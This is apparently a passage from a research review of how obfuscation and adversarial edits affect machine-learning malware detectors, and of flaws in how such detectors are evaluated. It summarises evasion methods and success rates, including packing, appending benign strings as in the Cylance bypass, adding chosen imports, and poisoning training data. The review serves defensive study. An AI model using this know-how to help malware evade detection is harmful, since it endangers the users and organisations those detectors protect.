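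The number of altered features therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a classifier's performance will suffer. A decision tree uses only the features on the path a file takes through it, so one change at an important split can affect the verdict more than thousands of changes elsewhere. Molina-Coronado and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure how stable the verdicts are, because features that rarely change are not necessarily the ones that matter.

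Averaging over tools can hide a serious weakness. For API functions under reflection, the score was 0.95 with one tool and almost 1.00 with another, but only 0.31 with the third. The specialised features, which should have resisted obfuscation, were less stable than plain permissions under every technique.

### A detector built from stable features

Molina-Coronado and colleagues used these results to build a detector from the feature families that were both accurate and stable, which were permissions, API functions and strings. They trained a random forest on these 4,683 features, using the same unobfuscated apps, and compared it with Drebin, a linear classifier with 253,881 features, and RevealDroid, a random forest designed to resist obfuscation.

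| Detector | Unobfuscated apps: malware caught / benign flagged | Obfuscated apps: malware caught / benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, API functions and strings | 92.0% / 6.5% | 88.9% / 4.4% |
| API functions only | 92.8% / 8.1% | 85.8% / 6.0% |
| Drebin | 91.4% / 10.3% | 87.6% / 8.8% |
| RevealDroid | 85.6% / 11.7% | 83.2% / 12.0% |

Combining feature families helped because each obfuscation technique disabled only some of them. For example, encryption removed the strings but left the permissions and API functions. Adding components and opcode pairs as features brought no further gain.

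Most of these detectors had a slightly lower false positive rate on obfuscated apps, whereas packing raised the rate sharply in Fleshman and colleagues' Windows experiment. A plausible reason is that the Android training set contained no obfuscated apps, so the forest could not learn to associate obfuscation with malware. Even so, a false positive rate of 4.4% is far above the antivirus industry's target.

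The comparison probably favours the new detector a little, because Molina-Coronado and colleagues chose its three families after seeing how all seven performed on the apps they later used for the final test. With only seven options, the bias should be small, but the gap between their detector and Drebin is small too.

They also tested one technique at a time, and a combination could harm the detector more. Reflection hides the names of API functions, but those names usually remain in the app as readable strings. Encrypting the strings as well would weaken two of the detector's three feature families at once.

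### Earlier findings on antivirus products and detectors

Commercial products had done worse in an earlier and larger test. Hammad, Garcia and Malek (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations*, used seven tools and 29 strategies to make 73,362 obfuscated apps from 3,000 benign and 3,000 malicious ones, then scanned them with more than 60 antivirus products. Most of the products were severely affected even by what they called trivial changes, which leave the app's code as it was, such as signing the same app with a different certificate.

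A new certificate would not affect a forest that uses permissions and API functions as features. The failures therefore suggest that many products were matching signatures of known files, and they provide little evidence about statistical classifiers. As in the later study, the results depended on the tool as well as the technique. Combined strategies generally evaded the products no better than single ones, but this may not hold for a classifier that relies on several feature families, as the example of reflection and encryption shows.

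Hammad and colleagues found that the share of obfuscated apps that still installed and behaved like the originals ranged from 0% to 62%. Malware that does not run is useless to an attacker, so evasion rates that include broken apps overstate the threat. The results of Molina-Coronado and colleagues may have the same problem, because they counted the apps that a tool managed to rebuild and noted that the tools' changes to library code may break some of them.

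Bacci, Bartoli and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Code Obfuscation on Android Malware Detection*, compared a detector based on static features with one based on dynamic analysis. Obfuscation greatly worsened the static detector's performance but did not affect the dynamic one. Adding obfuscated samples to the training data reduced the harm.

That remedy is convincing only if the added samples include benign apps. Otherwise a classifier can learn to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware, as classifiers on Windows did with packing, and this would fail on Google Play, where obfuscation is common. Molina-Coronado and colleagues criticise several studies, including one of their own from 2023, for obfuscating only malware. They do not name Bacci and colleagues, but the same objection applies to the 2018 result because its main comparison covers only malware.

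*DWFS-Obfuscation* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) selected features that were both informative and stable under obfuscation, and used them to sort malicious apps into eight families. The F1 score was 95.56% on the original apps and 92.28% on obfuscated ones. This supports choosing stable features, but the study included no benign apps, so it could not measure false alarms.

In *AndroWasm*, Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2026) tested two toy malware samples with harmful content hidden in WebAssembly, a binary format designed for web browsers. Their results suggest that antivirus engines can also react to the obfuscation itself.

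| Sample | Original | Hidden in WebAssembly | Ordinary obfuscation (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 27 of 66 engines | 7 | 14 |
| Spyware | 1 | 1 | 14 |

For the ransomware, WebAssembly halved detections compared with ordinary obfuscation. For the spyware, ordinary obfuscation raised detections from one to 14. Since both samples ended up at about 14, some engines may have been responding to marks of the obfuscation tool and not to the program inside. Soi and colleagues could have tested this by running a benign app through the same tool, but did not. Two toy samples are also too few to estimate how often real malware would escape detection.

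### Rewriting instructions on Windows

Instruction substitution changes a program's opcode features but usually not its imports or strings. Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, automatically rewrote 3,000 binaries to find which features changed. When they rewrote one program 100 times in succession, some of its opcode counts stopped changing after about 13 rounds but others kept changing, so there was no single rewritten form for a classifier to learn.

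In a separate experiment, Redondo and Ríos Insua trained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as an independent piece of evidence, on equal numbers of benign programs and unaltered malware. They then tested it on benign programs and rewritten malware. Over 1,000 repetitions, accuracy fell "approximately by 31%", but they do not say whether this means percentage points or a relative drop.

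The classifier was 86% accurate in the earlier test on unaltered malware from the same source. A drop of 31 percentage points would leave 55%, and a relative drop of 31% would leave about 59%. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier flagged 21% of benign files in the earlier test, and the rewriting did not change those files. If that rate held, the classifier caught between 31% and 40% of the rewritten malware, compared with 97% before, so it missed most of the malware on either reading.

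The result may not apply to other models. Opcode counts tend to change together when a tool rewrites code, and naive Bayes treats each change as separate evidence, which probably makes it more fragile than a forest. A version of naive Bayes that recorded only whether each feature was present did better than versions that used counts or continuous values. This makes sense if substitution mostly changes how often an instruction occurs and seldom removes it.

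The classifier may also have been weak from the start because its benign examples were only 542 programs from clean Windows installations, the kind of files that misled the n-gram models of Raff and colleagues.

Redondo and Ríos Insua also built a classifier that accounts for the original programs an attacker could have turned into the file it receives. It was more accurate on obfuscated malware than the best version of naive Bayes, which suggests that part of the loss in accuracy came from not accounting for the attacker.

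### Adding benign features to malware

Malware authors sometimes hide malicious code inside a copy of a useful app, which adds a large amount of benign content without removing anything. *Feature-level Malware Obfuscation in Deep Learning* (Dillon, 2020) simulated this with 89,678 Android apps, 28,498 of them malicious. The features were permissions, API calls and intents, which are the messages Android components use to request actions from one another. Dillon trained a deep neural network on 70% of the apps. For the test, he added the features of a randomly chosen benign app to each malicious app in the remaining 30%.

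When API calls were the only features, the network's miss rate rose from 3% to 55%. Overall accuracy fell by only about 15 percentage points, because malware made up less than a third of the test set. The added features were chosen at random, not for their effect on the network. The network had evidently learned to treat signs of benign software as evidence that a file was not malicious, so adding them could change its classification even when all the malicious features remained visible.

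Dillon then retrained the network, adding features from random benign apps to the malicious training examples and changing the additions on every pass through the data. With all three feature types, the retrained network did almost as well on the altered malware as the original network had on unaltered malware. API calls alone were enough to reject most of the altered malware, but permissions or intents alone gave much worse results.

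The objection about one-sided training data also applies to this result. Only malware received extra features, both in training and in the test. An app with the features of two apps will tend to have an unusually long feature list, so the network could have learned that a long list means malware. It would then do well in Dillon's test but wrongly flag large benign apps. Adding a second benign app's features to some of the benign examples would have shown whether this was happening.

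Dillon worked in feature space, without building any apps, so the 55% may not carry over to working malware. Adding API calls to a real app means adding code, which also changes its size, strings and opcodes. A detector that uses those features would have more evidence than Dillon's network did. Merging two apps can also break them, and Hammad and colleagues found that many apps stopped working properly after much smaller changes.

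Other differences could make a real attack more successful. Dillon assumed that an attacker can add features but cannot hide existing ones, but in experiments by Molina-Coronado and colleagues, reflection hid many API functions from static analysis. An attacker could also choose which features to add to evade a particular detector, as in the optimised attacks studied mainly on Windows. The miss rate for working apps could therefore be higher or lower than 55%.

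## What have adversarial evasion studies measured?

Dillon made random additions to malware, but in most adversarial evasion studies the attacker chooses changes meant to evade a particular detector and keep the file working. These studies show that adding benign-looking content can get malware past most static detectors, including random forests. Reported success rates range from about 10% to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests.

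### How the tests work

The usual result is an evasion rate. Researchers take malicious files that the detector catches, alter them, and count how many the detector now labels benign:

$$\text{evasion rate} = \frac{\text{detected files that become undetected}}{\text{files detected before the change}}$$

The evasion rate depends first on what the attacker knows, and Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) group attacks on this basis in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker who has the whole model can calculate which small change to a file lowers its malicious score the most. This requires a gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. Neural networks have gradients, but a random forest's score jumps as features cross their cut-offs, so the method does not work on it directly. An attacker who sees only scores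 can try changes and keep those that lower the score. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets no sign of progress until the verdict flips.

Attackers who have no access to the detector can use a transfer attack. They alter files until a substitute model classifies them as benign, then try the same files on the detector.

The query budget is the number of times the attacker may submit versions of a file to the detector. Several recent studies allow 500 queries per file. Researchers also limit the size of the change, which they count in bytes, added features or separate edits. Anderson and colleagues allowed ten edits per file, partly because a long run of identical edits would itself be recognisable.

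Finally, the altered file has to work. Some researchers run it in a sandbox to check for the original behaviour. Others use only edits that should preserve behaviour and skip the check, which is quicker but less reliable. Anderson and colleagues designed all their edits to preserve behaviour, but when they ran ten of the files that had evaded detection, only eight worked. They attribute the failures to malware that breaks the rules of the PE format or uses it in unusual ways, which the editing software can mishandle.

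### Early attacks on Windows detectors

Anderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their program chose among edits such as adding unused imports, renaming sections and packing the file. It earned a reward when the detector's verdict changed to benign, and it had no access to the detector's score. The detector was a gradient-boosted tree model trained on 100,000 files, with its threshold set to a false positive rate of about 1%, at which it caught about 90% of malware.

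One study trained an editing program for 50,000 edits, then tested it on 200 new files from each of four collections and compared its results with those of random edits.

| Malware collection | Evasion rate, learned edits | Evasion rate, random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware from VirusShare | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

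With 200 files per collection, gaps of one to three points could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the learning helped. Packing was the edit that succeeded most often in three of the four collections. If only eight in ten of the altered VirusShare files worked, as in the small check, the real evasion rate for that collection would be about 19%. The figures may also be too high because the learning program received a description of each file much like the one the detector used.

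Demetrio and colleagues published a stronger attack, GAMMA, in 2021. It adds content from benign programs to a malicious file, in places where that content never runs. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful variants, chooses what to add. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) cites a VirusTotal test on 200 malicious files, in which GAMMA cut the average number of antivirus engines flagging a file by about a quarter, from 46.56 to 34.50.

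Evasion rates depend on both the target and the attack. In *MERLIN* (2022), another reinforcement learning attack evaded MalConv 100% of the time and an image-based detector 98% of the time. It evaded a gradient-boosted model trained on EMBER features 67% of the time, and a different learning method raised that rate to 74.2%. The same change of method raised the rate against a commercial antivirus product from 30% to 70%.

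### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Ashkenazy and Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that a commercial product had the same weakness. Cylance's antivirus engine, a neural network then owned by BlackBerry, gave great weight to text associated with a particular online game. When they appended selected strings to malicious files, the engine often scored the files as benign. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the work took about a week. The researchers did not warn the vendor first because they did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability.

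Estimates of the Cylance bypass's success rate vary. The researchers wrote that it worked on all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384 files. SecurityWeek reported over 83% for the same 384 files. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The method did not require rewriting the malware, so an attacker with little skill could have used it.

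Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said that the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. To fix the problem, the company added tampering checks to the software that extracts features, made the model detect when certain features carry a disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

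The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular strings Skylight had used, but doubted that it would solve the general problem, because the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It also thought the researchers' method of finding influential features would probably work on other products that rely on machine learning.

Aghakhani and colleagues explain why the engine might have favoured games. Games often use packing and obfuscation to prevent cheating and copying, so they look like malware to a static detector. A vendor must either accept many false alarms on games or train the model to classify them as benign, which malware can exploit by imitating games.

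### Evading a forest trained on balanced packers

In Experiment XI, Aghakhani and colleagues attacked a random forest trained so that it couldn't use the packer to tell malicious files from benign ones. The training set had 3,956 unpacked benign, 3,956 packed benign and 7,912 malicious files, with the packed files of both classes spread evenly across the same packers. Before the attack, the forest flagged 9.70% of benign files as malicious and missed 5.33% of malware.

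The researchers altered all 2,494 malicious test files that the forest had detected. They looked for byte n-grams and strings that were more common in benign files than in malicious ones and added the corresponding content to each file. They report using a sandbox to check that the files' behaviour had not changed, but they do not say how many files they checked.

| Forest's confidence that the altered file is benign | Benign features added, on average | Files that reached it |
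|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (enough to change the verdict) | 34.24 | 2,483 of 2,494 (99.6%) |
| Above 0.9 | 69.92 | 1,966 of 2,494 (78.8%) |

The second row shows that a defender who lowered the forest's threshold to a malicious score of 0.1 would still have missed 1,966 of these files. The false alarm rate would also have risen far above the original 9.70%.

The attacker in this experiment knew a good deal, including the kinds of features the forest used and which of them were common in benign files. Aghakhani and colleagues state neither a query budget nor a limit on added bytes. Their result is therefore close to a worst case for this forest. It still shows that balancing the packers in the training data removed one shortcut but left the forest dependent on other cues that an attacker could easily copy.

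### Why added content changes the verdict

A linear model gives the simplest case. Its score is

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the feature's weight, and $b$ is a constant. Features that are more common in benign files tend to get negative weights. Suppose a file's score is 4, which a logistic model converts to a 98% probability of malice. Adding 34 features with a weight of −0.15 each lowers the score by 5.1 to −1.1, or a probability of 25%. Every sign of malice is still present, but the new features outweigh it.

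The negative weights come from sound statistics. Mohammed and Zhang found the certificate fragment in 63% of benign files and 4% of malicious ones, so its presence, taken alone, divides the odds that a file is malicious by about 16. This inference fails once attackers start putting content from benign programs into malware, because that content does not hinder them.

In a random forest, an added feature can change a tree's vote by sending the file to a leaf full of benign training examples. In Experiment XI, the forest's mean confidence was 0.89 on packed files that it classified correctly. For a malicious file at that level to be classified as benign, about two in five trees would have to change their votes. The forest's feature list contained up to 29,900 n-grams and strings, and adding an average of 34 was enough to change the classification.

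Removing evidence of malice is usually harder than adding content, since the program may need the imports and instructions that mark it as malicious. Some defences therefore restrict the model so that added content can never lower the malicious score.

### Adding imports

Which features an attacker adds matters far more than how many. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a detector that uses only a program's imported functions. Of the 3,799 Windows files in the study, 678 were malicious and the rest were benign software in five categories, such as office and security tools. The detector combined two random forests and two logistic regressions to classify each file as malware or one of the five benign categories.

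For each malicious file, the attack first identified the benign category that the file most resembled. A neural network then proposed imports to add, without removing any. The researchers compared the attack with two simpler methods, one that added the most common imports in that benign category and one that added random imports. They repeated the procedure 20 times and averaged the results.

| Imports added | Malware caught, learned choice | Malware caught, most common benign imports | Malware caught, random imports |
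|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Random imports had almost no effect, so adding meaningless content was not enough to evade this detector. Of the files that evaded it after 20 learned imports were added, 99% were classified in the benign category that the attack targeted. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports.

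Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the feature set and has representative training data but doesn't know the detector's internal parameters. Their attack also used the detector's probabilities for the training files to build an imitation of the detector for training the neural network. A real attacker would have to obtain those probabilities, and the researchers leave open how well the attack works with queries alone.

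Most of the experiment took place in feature space. To check the result on real files, the researchers added 50 imports to each of ten malicious programs and submitted the original and altered versions to VirusTotal. The average number of engines raising an alarm fell from 48.7 to 22.3 out of about 71. Ten files are a small sample, and the added imports also changed other features of the files. The researchers report no control with 50 random imports, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the choice of imports. They also do not report running the altered programs.

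### Thirty detectors under the same attacks

These studies attacked different detectors in different ways, whereas EXE-Bench, which Ponte and colleagues published in July 2026, puts 30 detectors through the same tests. All were trained on the same part of a collection of 749,986 EMBER files from 2017 or earlier. One is a gradient-boosted model that uses EMBER's engineered features, and five are neural networks, of which four read raw bytes and one treats the file as an image. The other 24 apply six certification methods to each of the four byte-reading networks. These methods aim to prove that no change within a stated limit can alter a verdict.

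The benchmark gives each detector four scores between 0 and 1. The first, which the researchers call performance, is the F1 score on held-out files from the same collection. Where possible, they set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate. The second is the average F1 score over ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022, weighted by the number of files in each. The third measures robustness, and the fourth is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average time in seconds to classify a file without a graphics processor. The overall score is the mean of the four.

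For the robustness score, the researchers started from 5,000 unpacked programs in the test set and used three classes of attack. One overwrote header content that Windows ignores, one inserted a few kilobytes near the start of the file, and the third, GAMMA, added material from benign programs, up to megabytes of it. Each attack could use at most 500 queries per file. The researchers kept every altered file, whether or not the attack had succeeded, and tested it on all the other detectors.

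They measured the size of a change by edit distance, the smallest number of bytes that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original file into the altered one. The detection rate $DR_\epsilon$ is the share of altered files that a detector still flags when the change is at most $\epsilon$ bytes. Robustness is the area under this curve, divided by the largest possible area:

$$R = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} DR_\epsilon \, d\epsilon$$

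Their formula for $DR_\epsilon$ divides by all the altered files, whatever their size, so the rate would rise as the limit grows. They probably meant to divide by only the files within the limit.

A robustness score of 0.80 therefore means roughly 80% detection averaged over all sizes of change, not that a determined attacker fails four times in five. Large changes also dominate the average, although small ones are more worrying. If the largest change were 5 megabytes, changes below 50 kilobytes would account for only 1% of the score.

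| Detector | F1 on test files | F1 over time | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN (reads the first 100 KB) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN, best certified version overall | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv (reads the first 2 MB) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv (network imitating n-grams) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
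| ResNet18 (file as image) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| AvastConv (reads the first 500 KB) | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The gradient-boosted model had the highest score on every measure except speed, where a score of 0.87 corresponds to about 0.14 seconds per file. MalConv matched it on the test files but scored only 0.18 on robustness, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished the two. The image network failed against even the two smallest attacks, and the researchers advise against using such detectors.

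BBDNN's score of 0.79 may be partly due to how little of each file it reads, since content that GAMMA adds further into the file never reaches the network. An attack designed around that limit might be more effective. BBDNN overtook the gradient-boosted model only after attacks had added several megabytes. All six certified versions of BBDNN were less robust than the original, with scores from 0.45 to 0.62. Most classify pieces or altered copies of a file and take a vote, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that injected benign content changes the result of the vote.

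They conclude that engineered features still beat learning from raw bytes on most of the measures that matter in practice. The benchmark supports this for the models it contains, but only one of the 30 uses engineered features, so it cannot separate the benefit of the features from that of the boosted trees. It includes no random forest, and the result may not carry over to the one in Experiment XI, partly because EMBER's features mostly summarise a file through counts, sizes and proportions. An attacker can switch on an n-gram feature with a few bytes, but needs much more content to shift a histogram of the whole file.

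The attacks started only from unpacked files, because altering packed ones might have broken them. The scores therefore do not measure how well these detectors detect packed malware with additions, which is more common on Windows than unpacked malware. The certified models were tested only with attacks made against other models, since attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Their robustness scores are probably too high for this reason, though most were still low. The benchmark also leaves out adversarially trained models and attacks that rewrite a program's instructions.

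The overall ranking depends on weighting the four scores equally. Without the speed score, one certified version of BBDNN would rise from 22nd place to fourth.

### A dataset of altered malware

Košťál and Jureček got a much less favourable result against a model of the same type. They ran five published attack programs in six configurations on two collections of real malware. They kept at most one altered version of each file, usually the one that scored lowest on a gradient-boosted EMBER model from 2018.

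| Collection | Files the model detected before the attack | Of those, files that then evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by malware family | 18,750 of 44,607 (42%) | 18,441 (98.35%) |
| Labelled by malware type | 25,204 of 34,327 (73%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |

The detector missed more than half of the first collection even before any samples were modified. A newer model, from EMBER2024, detected 97.6% of that collection, and attacks aimed at it succeeded relatively rarely. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that the researchers tested through VirusTotal also performed well, though some other products on VirusTotal performed badly.

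Counting a success whenever any of six attacks works also raises the evasion rate. If each attack succeeded half the time, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 98.4% of files. Real attacks overlap, but the combined rate is still a poor guide to how well any single attack works. The researchers did not check whether the altered files worked. They did add a filter to catch errors by one program, which sometimes returned its input unchanged or gave the same output for several inputs. In the first collection, the model detected 3,001 files after alteration that it had missed before, and that same program had altered nearly all of them.

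Košťál and Jureček also used the altered files to poison a classifier's training data. When mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data for the first collection, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Unlike evading a finished detector, this attack requires getting mislabelled files into the vendor's training set.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

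The table lists four studies that attacked tree-based models or ensembles containing them.

| Study | Model attacked | Size of the change | Check that altered files work | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Gradient-boosted trees | Up to 10 edits | 8 of 10 worked | 10–24% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Random forest | 34 added features on average | Sandbox | 99.6% |
| Dautartas and colleagues | Forests and logistic regressions | 20 or 50 added imports | None reported | 70% or 95% |
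| Košťál and Jureček | Gradient-boosted trees | Files of up to 25 MB | None | 92–98% |

These rates are defined differently. Dautartas and colleagues divide by all malware, including the 12.5% that the detector missed before the attack, while the other three studies divide only by the files it had caught. If the detector still missed that 12.5% after the attack, the 70% that Dautartas and colleagues report becomes about 66% on the usual definition.

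The studies also use different thresholds. A lower false positive rate requires a higher threshold, so malware needs a smaller reduction in its score to evade detection. Anderson and colleagues used a threshold with a false positive rate of about 1%. Košťál and Jureček took theirs from a 2017 model with a rate below 0.1% and applied it to the 2018 model without rechecking the rate. The forest in Experiment XI flagged 9.70% of benign files, so it would have been even easier to evade at a commercially acceptable false positive rate.

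Evasion rates can differ by a factor of almost nine depending on the attacker's access to the target classifier. *MERLIN* reports that a program trained against MalConv evaded it 100% of the time. AMG, one of the attack programs that Košťál and Jureček used, was trained against an EMBER model. In its developers' tests, it evaded that model 53.84% of the time but MalConv only 11.41% of the time. The developers also found that random edits evaded commercial products more often than AMG did, at 11.65% against 2.31%.

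Studies also differ in the random edits they use as a baseline. Anderson and colleagues drew theirs from a set that included packing, and these edits worked about as well as the learned ones. Dautartas and colleagues used random imports, which had almost no effect. VirusTotal results need careful interpretation too, because its engines may run with different settings from the products that customers install.

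A commercial product also contains more than one detector. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a system that applies signatures, then a gradient-boosted static model, then a model that reads records of a program's behaviour. They argue that testing a single layer can overstate or understate the threat from evasion. Content copied from benign programs can trigger a signature, so an attack that beats the static model may fail against the whole system. But an attacker can concentrate on the files that get through every layer.

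Ponte and colleagues defined four attackers. One knew nothing about the system, one knew the signatures, one knew the static model, and one knew both. Each attack started from the same 700 malicious files and used at most 500 queries per file, against a copy of the known layers or a substitute for them. Attackers who knew more did better. To save time, some versions of the system run a program only when the static model is unsure about it. Ponte and colleagues found that this makes the system easier to evade, because a file that the static model confidently labels benign never reaches the behavioural layer.

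## Why can a detector score well in tests and fail in use?

Researchers usually take their test files from the same collection as their training files. If the malware in that collection tends to use certain packers, a detector can score well by recognising those packers, then fail on legitimate packed software or on malware that uses an unfamiliar packer. Scores are also inflated because the labels often come from antivirus products that themselves react to packing, and because test sets usually contain a much larger share of malware than real computers do.

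### Relatives on both sides of the split

Most studies split their files at random, either once or repeatedly in cross-validation. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split scatters each family across the training and test sets. Suppose a family has five files, one of which is in the test set. If 70% of all files go into training, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is $1 - 0.3^4$, or about 99%. The detector can catch the test file because it resembles a relative seen in training, but in use it will meet families that did not exist when it was trained. A random split also scatters files that share a packer across both sets.

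Grouping malware by family is difficult because packers make unrelated programs look alike. In *Family Ties*, Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues grouped 79,993 labelled malware files using eleven common similarity measures. Packers, installers and related tools could explain up to 45% of the groups that wrongly mixed families when the grouping used fuzzy hashes, which give similar codes to similar files.

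### Putting the files in order of time

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how far such tests inflate results for Android malware and proposed three rules for a realistic test. Every training file must be older than every test file. The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates, since a classifier could otherwise tell them apart by age, for example from functions that only newer versions of Android offer. The share of malware in the test set must also be close to its share among Android apps in use, which they estimated at about 10%.

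They applied the rules to two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. MaMaDroid is a random forest whose features describe which functions call which. The table gives F1 scores when the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

| Test design | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
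| Cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Train on newer apps, test on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 10% malware, the forest's score fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when the test followed chronological order. This drop is not visible in the two right-hand columns, where 90% of the test files are malicious. With that mix, a detector that flags every file has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95, so scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are no evidence that the detectors could tell malicious files from benign ones.

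Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a single number for performance over time, the area under time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1 + s_N}{2} + s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_{N-1}\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is a score such as F1 in the $k$-th of $N$ test periods, and the first and last periods count half as much as the others. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the AUT is 0.7. Over the 24 test months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using Drebin's features 0.64. MaMaDroid had the highest originally published score of the three, up to 0.99, so the rules changed the ranking as well as the scores.

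Testing a detector on samples newer than its training data does not isolate the effect of obfuscation. New malware families and new versions of Android also contribute to the decline in performance, and a detector that relies on recognising a packer will still pass if malware authors keep using that packer throughout the test period. Aghakhani and colleagues controlled the packers but left the effect of time for future work.

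Drift may also be less severe outside Android. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps, found it less pronounced in their Windows and PDF case studies. It can still be severe over longer gaps, as in EXE-Bench, where MalConv's score fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

### Ten pitfalls, and how recent work avoids them

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten common mistakes. The table gives examples of how they apply to malware detection.

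| Pitfall | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | All the benign files come from Windows installations |
| Label inaccuracy | The antivirus verdicts behind the labels are wrong or change later |
| Data snooping | Researchers select features using the test files |
| Spurious correlations | A packer's marks separate the classes |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose the detection threshold on the test files |
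| Inappropriate baseline | The study compares a complex model only with similar ones |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The study reports accuracy but no false positive rate |
| Base rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare malware is when they interpret the results |
| Lab-only evaluation | The test uses a closed collection with no change over time |
| Inappropriate threat model | No attacker tries to evade the detector |

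"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common problems in how machine learning is applied and evaluated. Each paper had at least three of them. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%.

They also showed how one pitfall can lead to another. They first trained Drebin on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. In this mixed collection, one of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address of Google Play, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play as well, the share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

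Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained five detectors on benign apps from one source and malicious apps from another. The F1 scores were between 0.81 and 0.94, but fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 when the researchers swapped the sources in the test set. Aghakhani and colleagues had seen the same kind of drop when they swapped packers between the classes.

Following the TESSERACT rules is not enough to make a test reliable, according to Chow and colleagues. Two datasets that obeyed the rules and covered the same years gave clearly different scores for the same five detectors. Results also depend on which years are used. With training data from 2014 and a test on 2015, Drebin beat the detector MalScan by 0.71 to 0.45 on one dataset. With training data from 2017 and a test on 2018, MalScan won by 0.83 to 0.80. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend averaging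 scores over several time splits.

Chow and colleagues checked 42 Android datasets against their own five recommendations, on dates, time splits, app stores, labels and size, and found that 40 broke at least three. Researchers had tested only seven of the 42 on more than one time split. Many of these datasets are older than the recommendations, so breaking them is weak evidence of carelessness. But published Android results still rarely rest on data that Chow and colleagues consider sound.

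Ponte and colleagues report that most evaluations of Windows detectors still ignore time and that researchers choose detection thresholds inconsistently. By contrast, a newer paper, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), orders files by the week in which VirusTotal first received them and sets the threshold using the last weeks of the training period. It also runs the same detector on a random split of the same files to measure how much the random split inflates the score.

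Even this depends on reliable dates. Chow and colleagues found that the date VirusTotal first received an Android app matched its Google Play release date little better than a random date would. Windows has no central store that could supply release dates instead.

### How the dataset changes the result

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, the 2023 study that found almost no link between packing and detection accuracy, also shows how much the training collection matters. Dambra, Han and colleagues gathered 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign ones. They trained random forests on static features, dynamic features from a sandbox, or both, and tested them by cross-validation and then on malware from about 1,500 families absent from the training data.

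They repeated the experiment with uneven family sizes, copied from a public dataset in which most families have only a few files.

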